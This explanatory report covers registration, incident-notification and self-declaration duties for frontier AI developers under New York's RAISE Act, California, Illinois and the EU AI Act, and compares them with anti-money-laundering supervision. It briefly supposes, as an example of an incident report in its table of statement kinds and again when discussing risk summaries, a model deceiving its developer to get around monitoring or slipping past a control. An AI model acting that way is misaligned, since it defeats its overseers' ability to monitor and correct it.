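# Registration and periodic self-declaration for frontier AI developers

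## What registration, declaration and notification mean

Registration and periodic self-declaration are ways to supervise an industry through its companies' own reports. A company joins an official register, files statements at set intervals about how it meets its duties, and tells the regulator when something serious goes wrong. Drug manufacturers, chemical suppliers and money transfer firms already follow such rules. From 1 January 2027 the largest developers of advanced AI models will too, at least in New York, where the state's Department of Financial Services will keep a register of them. A new office in the department, known as DIGIT, will run the scheme. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), and OpenAI and Anthropic are among the companies that must register before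 the new year.

The register covers "large frontier developers". Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It counts as large if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

Most of what DIGIT receives will be the company's own statements. How far an official can rely on them without visiting the company depends a good deal on the type of claim.

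### The terms, and how they differ from a licence

Registration means entering a company's identity, owners and contacts on an official list as a condition of doing the regulated activity. An official can learn little more from a register alone than who is active and whom to call.

A declaration is a statement, filed at set intervals, that a company meets stated duties. If a named person signs it and answers for its truth, it is a certification. The two can have identical wording, but the person who signs a certification puts their career at risk, which gives them a reason to ask colleagues for proof before it is filed. The contact person whom a developer names in the New York register is there to receive inquiries, not to answer for the truth of the filing.

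A duty to notify requires a developer to tell the regulator about a defined event within a set time. In New York the event is a "critical safety incident", and the developer has 72 hours from when it determines that one has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. This duty is harder to police than a duty to declare. Officials notice a missing declaration because it is due on a known date. Since a notification is due only after an incident, officials who receive none cannot tell whether the company had no incidents or concealed them.

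Licensing differs from all of these because the state must approve the activity before it starts. A filing requirement can resemble a licence when the activity is banned without it. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the section of the act that creates the register, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The section contains no approval step, so a company that has filed and paid its share of the office's costs may carry on. An official who finds the filing alarming has no application to refuse and must use some other power after the fact.

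### How money laundering supervision works

Financial crime supervisors have relied on registers, declarations and reports for decades, so their field is a natural place to test ideas for similar rules on AI developers. Money laundering means disguising criminal proceeds as lawful money. Criminals usually need a business to handle the money, so governments place duties on the businesses.

The common template comes from the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body founded in 1989. Its first forty Recommendations, issued in 1990, targeted the laundering of drug money, and it later extended them to other crimes and the financing of terrorism. FATF (2012), the current set, which the Task Force has amended periodically, is addressed to countries, and each country writes its own law to match. More than 180 countries have endorsed the standards.

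Supervised firms include banks and other financial institutions, money transfer and currency exchange businesses, and firms that deal in virtual assets. Outside finance, they include casinos, estate agents, dealers in precious metals and stones, lawyers, notaries, accountants, and businesses that set up companies. Many of these have duties only for part of their work. For example, the rules apply to a lawyer when buying property for a client, and to a jeweller when a customer pays cash above a threshold.

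A shop that sends money abroad for its customers must first be licensed or registered, and the authorities are supposed to look for shops that are neither. The shop must assess its exposure to money laundering, perhaps through large cash payments from people it has never met. It must verify each customer's identity from reliable, independent sources, find out who really owns any company it serves, and turn the business away if it cannot. It keeps records for at least five years, in enough detail for investigators to reconstruct a single transaction. If a customer starts splitting a large sum into small ones, the shop should promptly file a suspicious activity report (FATF calls it a "suspicious transaction report") with the financial intelligence unit, the national office that receives such reports. The law protects staff who report in good faith and forbids them from warning the customer.

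A supervisor then has to check that the shop does all this. Suppose it supervises 5,000 firms and has 50 inspectors, each of whom can complete ten thorough visits a year. The average firm would be inspected once a decade. To address this problem, FATF recommends a "risk-based approach", in which countries put more effort where the risk is greater and allow simpler measures where it is smaller. But to rank 5,000 firms by risk, a supervisor needs information about all of them, including those it will not visit soon, and the cheapest source is the firms themselves.

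The comparison with AI is imperfect, partly because New York's register will probably be short. Few companies pass both the computing and the revenue thresholds, so a regulator could in principle inspect every one of them every year. If it relies on filings instead, the reason must be something other than the number of companies, such as a lack of legal power to enter their premises or of staff who would understand what they saw.

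The other difference is that a developer reporting a critical safety incident is usually informing on itself, whereas a bank filing a suspicious activity report is mostly informing on a customer. The developer will therefore probably be slower to report.

### Four kinds of statement

Filings in both fields mix together claims that need quite different treatment. It helps to sort them by what they assert.

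| Kind of statement | What it asserts | AI example | Banking example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Who the company is | The names, offices and owners in a New York disclosure statement | A money transfer firm's entry on the official register |
| Documents | What papers it has | A published frontier AI framework, meaning the developer's written protocols for managing catastrophic risk | A bank's written programme against money laundering |
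| Practice | What it actually does | An account of the steps a developer took to follow its framework before releasing a model | A bank's statement that it verifies customers' identities before opening accounts |
| Events | What has happened | A report that a model deceived its developer to get around monitoring, outside any test and in a way that raised catastrophic risk | A suspicious activity report |

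The kinds of statement differ in what an outsider would need to catch a false one. An official can check facts about a company's identity against corporate registries and other people's filings. Statements about documents are even easier to check, because the official can ask for the document and read it. A framework may be vague or badly reasoned, but an official who has read it knows that it exists and what it says.

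Officials can easily read a developer's framework, but it is harder for them to check whether the developer follows it. Suppose a framework restricts access to unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters that hold what a model has learned, to a short list of approved staff. The company's access system records who can actually copy the weights, and that information may exist nowhere else. The RAISE Act prohibits a large frontier developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance with its framework, with an exception for statements made reasonably and in good faith. To enforce this prohibition, someone must still discover that a statement was false.

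The main concern with incident reports is that some are never filed, either because the company kept quiet or because its staff missed the event. Companies seldom have a reason to invent an incident, so the reports they do file are probably true in outline. Outsiders can sometimes report incidents that companies don't, and New York will let members of the public do so.

A single filing can contain claims about documents, practice and events. Large frontier developers must send New York a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months unless they agree another schedule with the office. Saying that an assessment exists is a claim about a document, saying that staff ran the tests it describes is a claim about practice, and reporting that a model slipped past a control is a claim about an event. An official who ticks a box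 marked "summary received" has confirmed only that a document arrived. A hurried reader can also easily confuse "we have a policy of testing every model before release", which is about a document, with "we tested every model before release", which is about practice.

### Checking from a desk and checking inside

A desk-based review is a check that officials make without entering the company's premises or internal systems. They work from the company's filings and can send a request for information, which is a formal demand for papers or answers, often with penalties for false replies. They can also use third-party data, which is information about the company from someone else, such as its cloud provider, bank, customers or employees.

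A desk review can be technically sophisticated. New York has set up a research centre at Binghamton University to test advanced AI systems, with more than 80 scientists and the computing power of Empire AI, a public-private partnership. Its scientists may learn a great deal about how a released model behaves. But the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly, as Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* pointed out, so its work is still a desk review under the definition used here.

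On-site verification is a check inside the company, with access to its staff, records and systems. Remote access is hard to classify. For example, an analyst who logs in to a developer's training logs and access records from a government office in Albany may see more than a visitor to the company would.

It is sensible to classify checks by depth of access, regardless of location. If the analyst can choose which records to open, follow a trail from one to the next, and question staff about what she finds, the check counts as on-site. If the company selects the files and uploads them to a shared folder, the check is desk-based, however many files there are. An inspector who spends a day in a company's meeting room watching its slides has not carried out on-site verification either. The distinction matters because false statements about practice usually come to light when officials find something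 the company did not select for them.

Equal depth is hard to achieve, and for some claims no connection will achieve it. For example, you can't tell whether the server room door is locked by logging in.

### Where the AI proposal came from

The idea of registering frontier developers is older than the laws. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argued that governments would need three building blocks: a process for writing safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators could see what developers were doing, and a way to make developers comply. Its 24 authors came from universities, policy institutes and AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, though not all of them endorsed every claim.

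"Frontier AI Regulation" argues that regulators who do not understand a technology, or know who is building it, tend to aim at the wrong targets or write rules that backfire. It proposes mandatory reporting as one of several remedies, along with voluntary disclosure, audits and whistleblower protection, and notes that publicly traded American companies have long had to file annual and quarterly reports. The paper does not expect filings to be enough. It argues that voluntary self-regulation and certification would probably fall short for frontier models, and suggests that regulators might need the power to demand information, investigate on site and require audits. It reserves licensing for the highest-risk activities, out of concern that requiring licenses for the models of 2023 would burden developers out of proportion to the danger.

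A year later, *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) set out what a register of models might contain. Before releasing a qualifying model to the public, a developer would report details such as the model's size, the computing power and data used to build it, its security measures and the results of any safety tests. The developer would then confirm or correct the entry twice a year. McKernon and colleagues deliberately left out licences and compulsory safety standards because they thought the science of testing was too immature to support them. New York later chose to register companies instead, and asks for information about particular models separately, in the reports that developers publish at release.

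McKernon and colleagues wanted developers to report mostly what they already knew, and expected governments to gain "significant regulatory advantages at little cost". Even a bare register can help with enforcement. They observed that ordinary company registration requires a firm to name someone who can accept legal papers, and that without such a person it is hard to begin a case against the firm. There was also a practical argument for making disclosure compulsory. The New York legislature found that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all developers gave consistent and sufficient information.

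One objection to self-declaration is that companies are assessing themselves. McKernon and colleagues warned that labs might "doctor or withhold information" where governments rely on developers' own monitoring of released models. The objection is stronger in New York, because each large developer reports on whether it follows a framework it wrote itself. Governor Kathy Hochul said "The stakes are too high to simply take AI companies at their word" when she launched the Binghamton centre in November 2026, according to Engadget.

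The objection that developers can make false declarations is much weaker for some filings than others. A developer would be foolish to risk lying about its owners for little gain, but it could overstate how faithfully it follows its own safety procedures for years without being detected. Financial supervisors have inspected firms and found that they fell short of what they had declared. Defenders of self-declaration can fairly reply that a regulator can punish a false written claim, and that people take more care over what they put in writing. But the threat of punishment deters a company only to the extent that it expects someone to check its claims eventually.

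## What the law now requires frontier developers to file

Three American states and the European Union now require frontier developers to file information about their models and safety work. New York and Illinois took most of their definitions from California's law, so a developer can reuse much of its paperwork across the three states. The EU's AI Act has a lower computing threshold and gives officials stronger powers to demand evidence. For an official, those powers matter as much as the list of required filings, because a filing will eventually leave a question unanswered.

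### New York's disclosure statement

Governor Hochul signed the first version of New York's law in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and a replacement bill followed on 6 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). She signed the final text on 27 March. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes that text as closer to California's law in some key definitions but markedly different elsewhere. One difference is the register, which has no equivalent in California.

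A large frontier developer joins the register by filing a disclosure statement. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* reproduces the list of what it must contain:

- the developer's identity and every name under which it does business
- the address of its principal place of business and of each office in New York State
- its main owners
- a first, second and third contact person, with contact details

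A privately held developer must list everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of it, or did at any time in the previous five years. A beneficial owner is the person who enjoys the benefits of ownership, even if the shares are in someone else's name. A publicly traded developer must list only owners of 50% or more, so many will probably have nobody to name. The state loses little information as a result, because federal securities rules already require most holders of more than 5% of a publicly traded company's voting shares to disclose their stakes.

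The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model's ownership changes or anything the developer reported materially changes.

The office publishes a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details. A competitor, journalist or employee can check the list for missing developers, which gives outsiders a small role in enforcement. The department also divides its running costs among the registrants in "pro rata shares", but the section does not specify what the shares are proportional to.

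### Whether the filing amounts to a declaration of compliance

The disclosure statement required by Section 1428 covers only facts about the developer's identity. Nobody at the company has to sign a statement that it follows its safety framework. Some press coverage makes the requirement sound more demanding. Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) says that developers must renew a "declaración de cumplimiento" (declaration of compliance) at least every two years, but Section 1428 requires no such declaration.

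DIGIT could try to require a signed promise of compliance. The section lets the office prescribe the form and decide what information it must contain. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* shows that the office can also adopt rules and consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. A company might argue in court that such a promise goes beyond "disclosure", but the wording looks fairly broad.

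The department's guidance does not seem to go that far yet. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a developer sets up access to the portal, confirms that the user has authority to act for it, and submits the required information. That confirmation covers only the user's authority, so it would not expose anyone to blame if the company's safety testing turned out to be worse than its framework promised.

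The closest thing to a compliance statement is in a separate transparency report, which a large developer must publish when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must summarise the steps the developer took to fulfil its framework for that model, and the act's ban on false or misleading statements covers this summary. But the report is due at release rather than at fixed intervals, and no named person has to take responsibility for it.

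### New York's other filings

A developer must use its own website to publish much of what New York requires. The safety framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, how it secures unreleased model weights, and how it manages risks from the models it uses internally. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification.

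Developers may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the full text for five years, but the act does not require them to show it to DIGIT. Under section 1429, sending frameworks to the office is one of the extra requirements that DIGIT may consider. Until it adopts such a rule, its officials may have to rely on the redacted public version.

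Frontier developers below the revenue threshold publish a much less detailed transparency report than large developers do. It gives the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions, a website and a way to contact the company. Large developers add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Either kind of developer can include this information in a "system card", the technical document that developers commonly publish with a new model.

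The quarterly summaries of risk from internal use go directly to DIGIT through a confidential channel. Current guidance sets the deadline at 30 days after the end of each calendar quarter, according to National Law Review, so a summary for the first quarter of 2027 would be due by 30 April. The statute requires a summary of "any assessment", so a company that made no assessment seems to have nothing to summarise. The framework partly closes this gap, because a large developer must describe in it how it assesses internal risk and must then do what it described. An official who receives an empty return should compare it with the framework before accepting it.

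In an incident report, the developer gives the date, a short and plain description, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer can amend the report later. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The statute is a little unclear on whether this replaces the 72-hour report to the state, but DIGIT says on its website that it does not, as Infobae reported.

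The duty to report incidents applies to every frontier developer, including those too small to register. A start-up that trains a very large model before it earns much revenue must report a critical safety incident to an office that may have no record of the company. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*, the attorney general can seek penalties only where a large frontier developer fails to report, so the act sets no penalty for a smaller company that fails to do so.

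The public will see little of what DIGIT receives. Incident reports and internal-use assessments are exempt from the state's freedom of information law, although the office may share them with other government bodies. From January 2028, the office must produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. With so few companies on the register, it may be hard to describe an incident usefully without revealing which company was involved.

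### DIGIT and its powers

Hochul proposed the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust in January 2026 with a much wider purpose than frontier AI. National Law Review's *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda* (2026) described a central body that would coordinate the state's work on online safety and technology, in line with recent laws on social media, algorithmic pricing and chatbots. The office may have to divide its attention between frontier developers and this other work.

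The office is also new. Its first full-time employee is Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who previously led compliance at the AI security company Theta Lake (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The governor announced his appointment as deputy director on 21 September 2026, just over three months before the duties begin. The department already had staff with expertise in cybersecurity and AI working on the law, and more full-time staff would follow, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*.

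Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ* reported that the state budget sets aside $10.4 million for the RAISE Act, to pay for computer systems and a team, and that the administration had not specified the office's final size. If the department recovered that whole sum from eight registrants in equal shares, each would pay $1.3 million, which is small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. A lack of money is thus unlikely to prevent New York from examining a handful of developers closely. The Binghamton research centre will also help DIGIT review frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

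A lack of legal power is more likely to constrain DIGIT. The article of state law that contains the RAISE Act gives DIGIT no express power to demand internal documents, question staff or enter a developer's offices. The text of the act published by the New York State Senate sets no deadline for a developer's contact person to answer inquiries and no penalty for ignoring them. DIGIT could write rules requiring more information, including details after an incident, but the developer would still choose what to send.

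Under the RAISE Act, New York's attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident, or fails to comply with its own framework. The last ground could be powerful because it lets a court enforce a company's voluntary promises, but proving a violation requires evidence from inside the company. The attorney general could obtain documents through discovery in a lawsuit, and New York's Executive Law separately lets her issue subpoenas when she investigates repeated or persistent illegality in a business. The RAISE Act preserves such existing remedies.

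Attorney General Letitia James has since set up a unit to enforce the state's AI laws and investigate potential harms, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). New York may therefore have one office that reads the filings and another that can compel evidence. The act tells DIGIT to consider passing incident reports and risk summaries to the attorney general, and much will depend on how readily it does so. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that a proposed successor bill would give regulators more authority to scrutinise how companies develop models.

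### California

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* found that California and New York require identical frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk the same way. The two states differ mostly in who receives the other filings and how quickly.

California has no register and created no specialist regulator. Developers send incident reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which mainly prepares for disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's ordinary deadline is three days, and it can start as soon as a developer reasonably believes an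 incident has occurred.

In California, large developers also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their internal-use risk assessments. The default is every three months, but a developer can set a different reasonable schedule by notifying the office in writing. In New York, DIGIT has to agree to a different schedule, so it can refuse one that would leave it without updates for a year.

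The act gives the Office of Emergency Services no express power to demand further documents or inspect a developer. It relies more on employees, protecting those who report serious dangers and requiring large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties when a developer breaches the filing duties.

### The European Union

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, regulates both models and the products built on them. Its heaviest duties for model developers apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The act presumes that a model belongs in this class, regardless of its developer's revenue, if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

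Under Article 52, a company must notify the European Commission without delay, and within two weeks at the latest, once a model meets the threshold or the company knows that it will. The duty can therefore apply before training ends. The notification must include the information needed to show that the threshold is or will be met. A company can argue that its model is an exception that poses no systemic risk despite its size, but it must still notify the Commission. The Commission publishes and updates a list of models with systemic risk.

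The EU's list resembles New York's register, but it covers models rather than companies. EU officials therefore learn about each new large model, possibly months before release. In New York, a company's statement can stay unchanged for two years while the company trains several generations of models.

The developer must also prepare detailed technical documentation and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request, evaluate and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The act leaves most of the detail to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that decline, as Meta did, must show by other means that they meet the same legal duties.

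Signatories agree to send the AI Office their safety framework and, for each model, a report setting out its risks, the safeguards and the reasons for thinking the remaining risk acceptable. They update the report at least every six months for their most capable models. The Code also replaces "without undue delay" with definite limits for a first incident report, which run from when the company learns that its model was involved:

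- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

Under the Code, the AI Office can see much that the public can't, because signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. In the American states, the framework is a public document, and the regulator has no guaranteed right to a fuller version.

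Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can request information and fine a company whose answer is incorrect, incomplete or misleading. If the information is not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through a programming interface or other technical means, including the source code. It can also require safety measures, restrict a model's availability on the European market, or have the model withdrawn or recalled. Companies that released a model before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make it comply.

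These powers go well beyond DIGIT's. However, the articles on model evaluation do not mention entering a company's offices, and access to a model may not show whether staff followed the company's own rules. The AI Act requires a signed "EU declaration of conformity" from providers of high-risk AI systems, such as certain tools for recruitment or medical use, but it does not require a signed declaration from developers of general-purpose models.

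### Illinois

Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. It closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of the California and New York laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Large developers must publish a framework, update it yearly, and issue a transparency report before deploying a new or substantially modified model.

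Illinois requires frontier developers to send incident reports to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general at the same time. Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* gives the deadline as 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Reporting directly to the attorney general avoids the handover between offices that New York's system depends on.

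The main novelty in Illinois is an annual audit by an independent third party, which the developer must hire. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) singles out this duty as a significant step beyond what the other two states require. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what it published. The auditor will therefore read passages that New York's officials may never see, although the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The developer then publishes a redacted audit report.

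Most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits do not begin until 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that only the attorney general can enforce the law.

### Federal law

The United States nearly had a federal filing duty. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, proposed requiring quarterly reports from companies that were training models using more than 10^26 operations or running very large computing clusters. The reports would have covered training plans, the ownership and protection of model weights, and safety test results. The proposal implemented an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, before the bureau had issued a final rule.

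Federal policy has since turned against the state laws. In December 2025 Trump signed an order calling for a "minimally burdensome" national framework and creating a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with it. Under the doctrine of pre-emption, valid federal law displaces conflicting state law. An executive order usually cannot do this by itself, so the administration needs an act of Congress or a victory in court. In September 2026 a White House official was still complaining to Spangler about "a patchwork of conflicting state laws".

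States have continued to regulate frontier developers despite the order. California's law has been in force for most of 2026, Illinois passed its own after the order, and New York opened its registration portal in November. A developer deciding in December whether to prepare its filings would be unwise to count on the federal government lifting these requirements before the January deadlines.

If a federal system is created, New York's act also lets DIGIT designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least roughly as strict as the state's. A developer could then declare that it will follow the federal rule and send New York copies of its federal reports. After making that declaration, it would violate state law if it broke the federal rule.

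### The four regimes compared

| | New York | California | European Union | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | 1 January 2027 | January 2026 | Enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| **Who files** | Large frontier developers; smaller ones publish basic model reports and report incidents | The same two groups, but with no register | Developers of models presumed to pose systemic risk above 10^25 operations, whatever their revenue | Mainly large frontier developers; incident duty covers frontier developers generally |
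| **What, and with whom** | Disclosure statement, internal-risk summaries and incident reports to DIGIT | Internal-risk summaries and incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services | Model notification to the Commission; frameworks, model reports and incident reports to its AI Office | Incident reports to the emergency management agency and attorney general; independent audit |
| **How often** | Statement every two years or on a material change; summaries quarterly by default | Summaries quarterly by default | Notification within two weeks; under the Code, reports on top models at least every six months | Framework update and audit every year |
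| **Incident deadline** | 72 hours; 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is imminent danger to life or of serious injury | 15 days; 24 hours on the same condition | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 72 hours; 24 hours on the same condition |
| **What is public** | List of registrants, redacted frameworks, model reports | Redacted frameworks, model reports | List of models; some summaries under the Code | Frameworks, model reports, redacted audit reports |
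| **Power to demand documents or enter** | No express power for DIGIT; attorney general can sue and has general subpoena powers | No express power for the Office of Emergency Services; attorney general can sue | Requests for information and model evaluations, backed by fines; no express right of entry in those articles | Developer must give its auditor the necessary materials; attorney general can sue |

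## Deciding who must register and keeping the register accurate

Officials can't check the filings of a developer that never registers. The New York legislature has already set the threshold for registration at 10^26 training operations and $500 million in revenue. DIGIT will have to apply it to companies that are near the threshold and may prefer to stay below it.

### Estimating a model's training operations

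An outsider can make a rough estimate from two figures. One is the number of parameters, or weights, in the model. The other is the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that the model learns from. For most language models:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction. It needs about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter, for a total of about six.

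Training a model with a trillion (10^12) parameters on 20 trillion (2 × 10^13) tokens would take an estimated 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is above the American threshold and twelve times the European one. Training a model with half as many parameters on the same text would take an estimated 6 × 10^25 operations. Its developer would have to notify the European Commission but would not count as a frontier developer in New York or California.

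Later training can push a company over the threshold. Developers often improve a finished model through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. The New York and California definitions count the computation used for this together with that of the original run. If the original run used 6 × 10^25 operations and reinforcement learning uses another 5 × 10^25, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^26 and the company becomes a frontier developer, possibly months after anyone there last checked the total.

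The advertised size of a model can also lead officials to overestimate its training compute. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those belong in the formula. If the trillion-parameter model used a tenth of its parameters for each token, training would take 1.2 × 10^25 operations, a tenth of what an official would calculate from the advertised size.

It is also unclear which computing power to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, ask whether to include the computing power used to write artificial training text, restart a failed run, or try a technique that turns out not to help. Suppose the smaller model above had only 3 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, for a total of 9 × 10^25, and that 10^13 tokens of its training text were written by another model with 10^12 parameters. Writing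 takes about two operations per parameter and token, so this adds 2 × 10^25. The total exceeds the American threshold only if the operations used to write the text count.

Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that states may answer such questions differently, so one state might cover a model that a neighbouring state does not. Companies would also have a reason to choose whichever counting method keeps them below the threshold. DIGIT could reduce both problems by publishing a counting rule, ideally the same one as California's.

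### Who can stay below the line

Some capable models can be trained with far less computation than the threshold of 10^26 operations. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, and the small model can gain much of the larger one's ability with a fraction of the computation. This matters little if the same company trained both, because the larger model already makes it a frontier developer. But a company that distils someone else's model may never come near the threshold.

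OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released in September 2024, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan judge that it would almost certainly have fallen outside SB 1047, a vetoed California bill with the same computing threshold. Models of this type also do better when they have longer to reason about a question, which a threshold on training compute does not measure.

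Companies can also divide a model's training between them. If one company trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and an unrelated company buys the model and adds 5 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, neither has used 10^26. California's definition depends on the computing power the developer used, so it probably covers neither company. New York adds affiliates' revenue together but seems to have no similar rule for their computing power.

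Foreign developers are not exempt if they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model even partly in New York. However, a developer abroad that publishes its model's weights for anyone to download could argue that it has deployed nothing in New York, even if local businesses run the model every day. Regulators can fine foreign companies that fail to register. Canada's financial intelligence agency fined KuCoin, a cryptocurrency platform incorporated in the Seychelles, C$19.6 million in 2025, partly for never registering, according to Mondaq's *A Line In The Sand*. But an agency may have trouble collecting such a fine if the company has no assets in the country.

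The revenue threshold also creates gaps. A laboratory that raised $5 billion from investors and spent $2 billion a year on training would not have to register if it sold nothing, however large its models were. And since the test uses the previous calendar year's revenue, a company whose sales jumped from $300 million in 2027 to $3 billion in 2028 could stay off the register until January 2029.

### Regulating companies instead of models

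Ball and Ramakrishnan would close that gap with a spending threshold. Their sample wording covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They expected rules for frontier AI to concern only five to ten American firms.

The argument for regulating companies rather than models is partly practical. Models change every few months, and a fixed computing threshold covers more and more of them as computing gets cheaper. The list of companies that can spend a billion dollars on research changes much more slowly, and legislators without technical training can follow it. A company-based rule also avoids arguments over whether a modified model is a "new" one. The regulator can instead ask each company at set intervals what dangerous capabilities it has found in any of its systems.

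They also argue that rules about a model's properties would miss dangers that do not come from any single model. A company might let a foreign state steal a valuable training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might also run hundreds of small models, each below the threshold, that are dangerous only when run together.

One objection is that a company could spread its spending among several legal entities. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators already have ways to treat commonly controlled companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious in such a small industry. Another objection is that dangerous capabilities may spread to models well behind the frontier, built by companies that spend far less. They think the largest developers would still need special rules then, but admit that they have no very good answer for the rest.

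The case for a company-based threshold seems strong for a register, because companies are the ones registering. But the best measure of a company's importance may not be the easiest to check. Auditors already examine revenue. Spending on "advanced" AI research is closer to what the regulator cares about, but a company has to divide up the cost of staff and chips that serve both research and ordinary customers, and it can do so in its own favour.

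New York combines a computing threshold with a revenue threshold, which gives the state a short list of companies that can afford the paperwork. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider mixed designs a sensible intermediate step. The legislature could keep this design and also cover well-funded laboratories that have no sales by requiring a frontier developer to register if it passes either the revenue threshold or a spending threshold.

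### The American register of money services businesses

The United States has been trying to register money transmitters, cheque cashers, currency dealers and similar firms for more than two decades. Congress ordered the register in 1994, and existing firms had until the end of 2001 to join. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, runs it.

By September 2004 the register had 21,058 entries. Fox (2004), in *Statement of William J. Fox*, his Senate testimony as FinCEN's director, compared this with an estimate of more than 200,000 money services businesses nationwide. The comparison makes coverage look worse than it was, because the estimate included about 40,000 post offices and many agents, such as corner shops that send money on behalf of Western Union. Neither group had to register. Fox still believed that a significant number of firms were breaking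 the rule.

Nobody knew how many firms should have been registered. The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Major Challenges Faced by FinCEN* (2005) cited 122,000 business locations, excluding post offices, from the 1997 study that Fox had used. A consultant estimated about 100,000, while an official at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which inspects these firms, thought that nearly 160,000 were unregistered. Smaller counts give better evidence. The IRS checked nearly 9,500 entries in its own database and found that 2,340 firms, about a quarter, had potentially failed to register. The auditors also asked 15 states for their lists of licensed firms and found 404 that were missing from the federal register.

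Some of the unregistered firms were hiding, while others had misread the exemption for agents or were groceries that cashed cheques on the side and did not think of themselves as financial businesses. The time needed to file probably did not deter them, because FinCEN now estimates that a first registration takes about 50 minutes, according to Money Laundering News' *FinCEN Notice and Request for Comment on MSB Registration Form* (2026).

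By the time of the 2005 audit, FinCEN had not penalised any firm for failing to register. Its officials worried that aggressive enforcement would drive firms further underground. The auditors replied that without penalties, firms might conclude that registration was unimportant. They also estimated that it could take the IRS up to 24 years to examine every business in its database.

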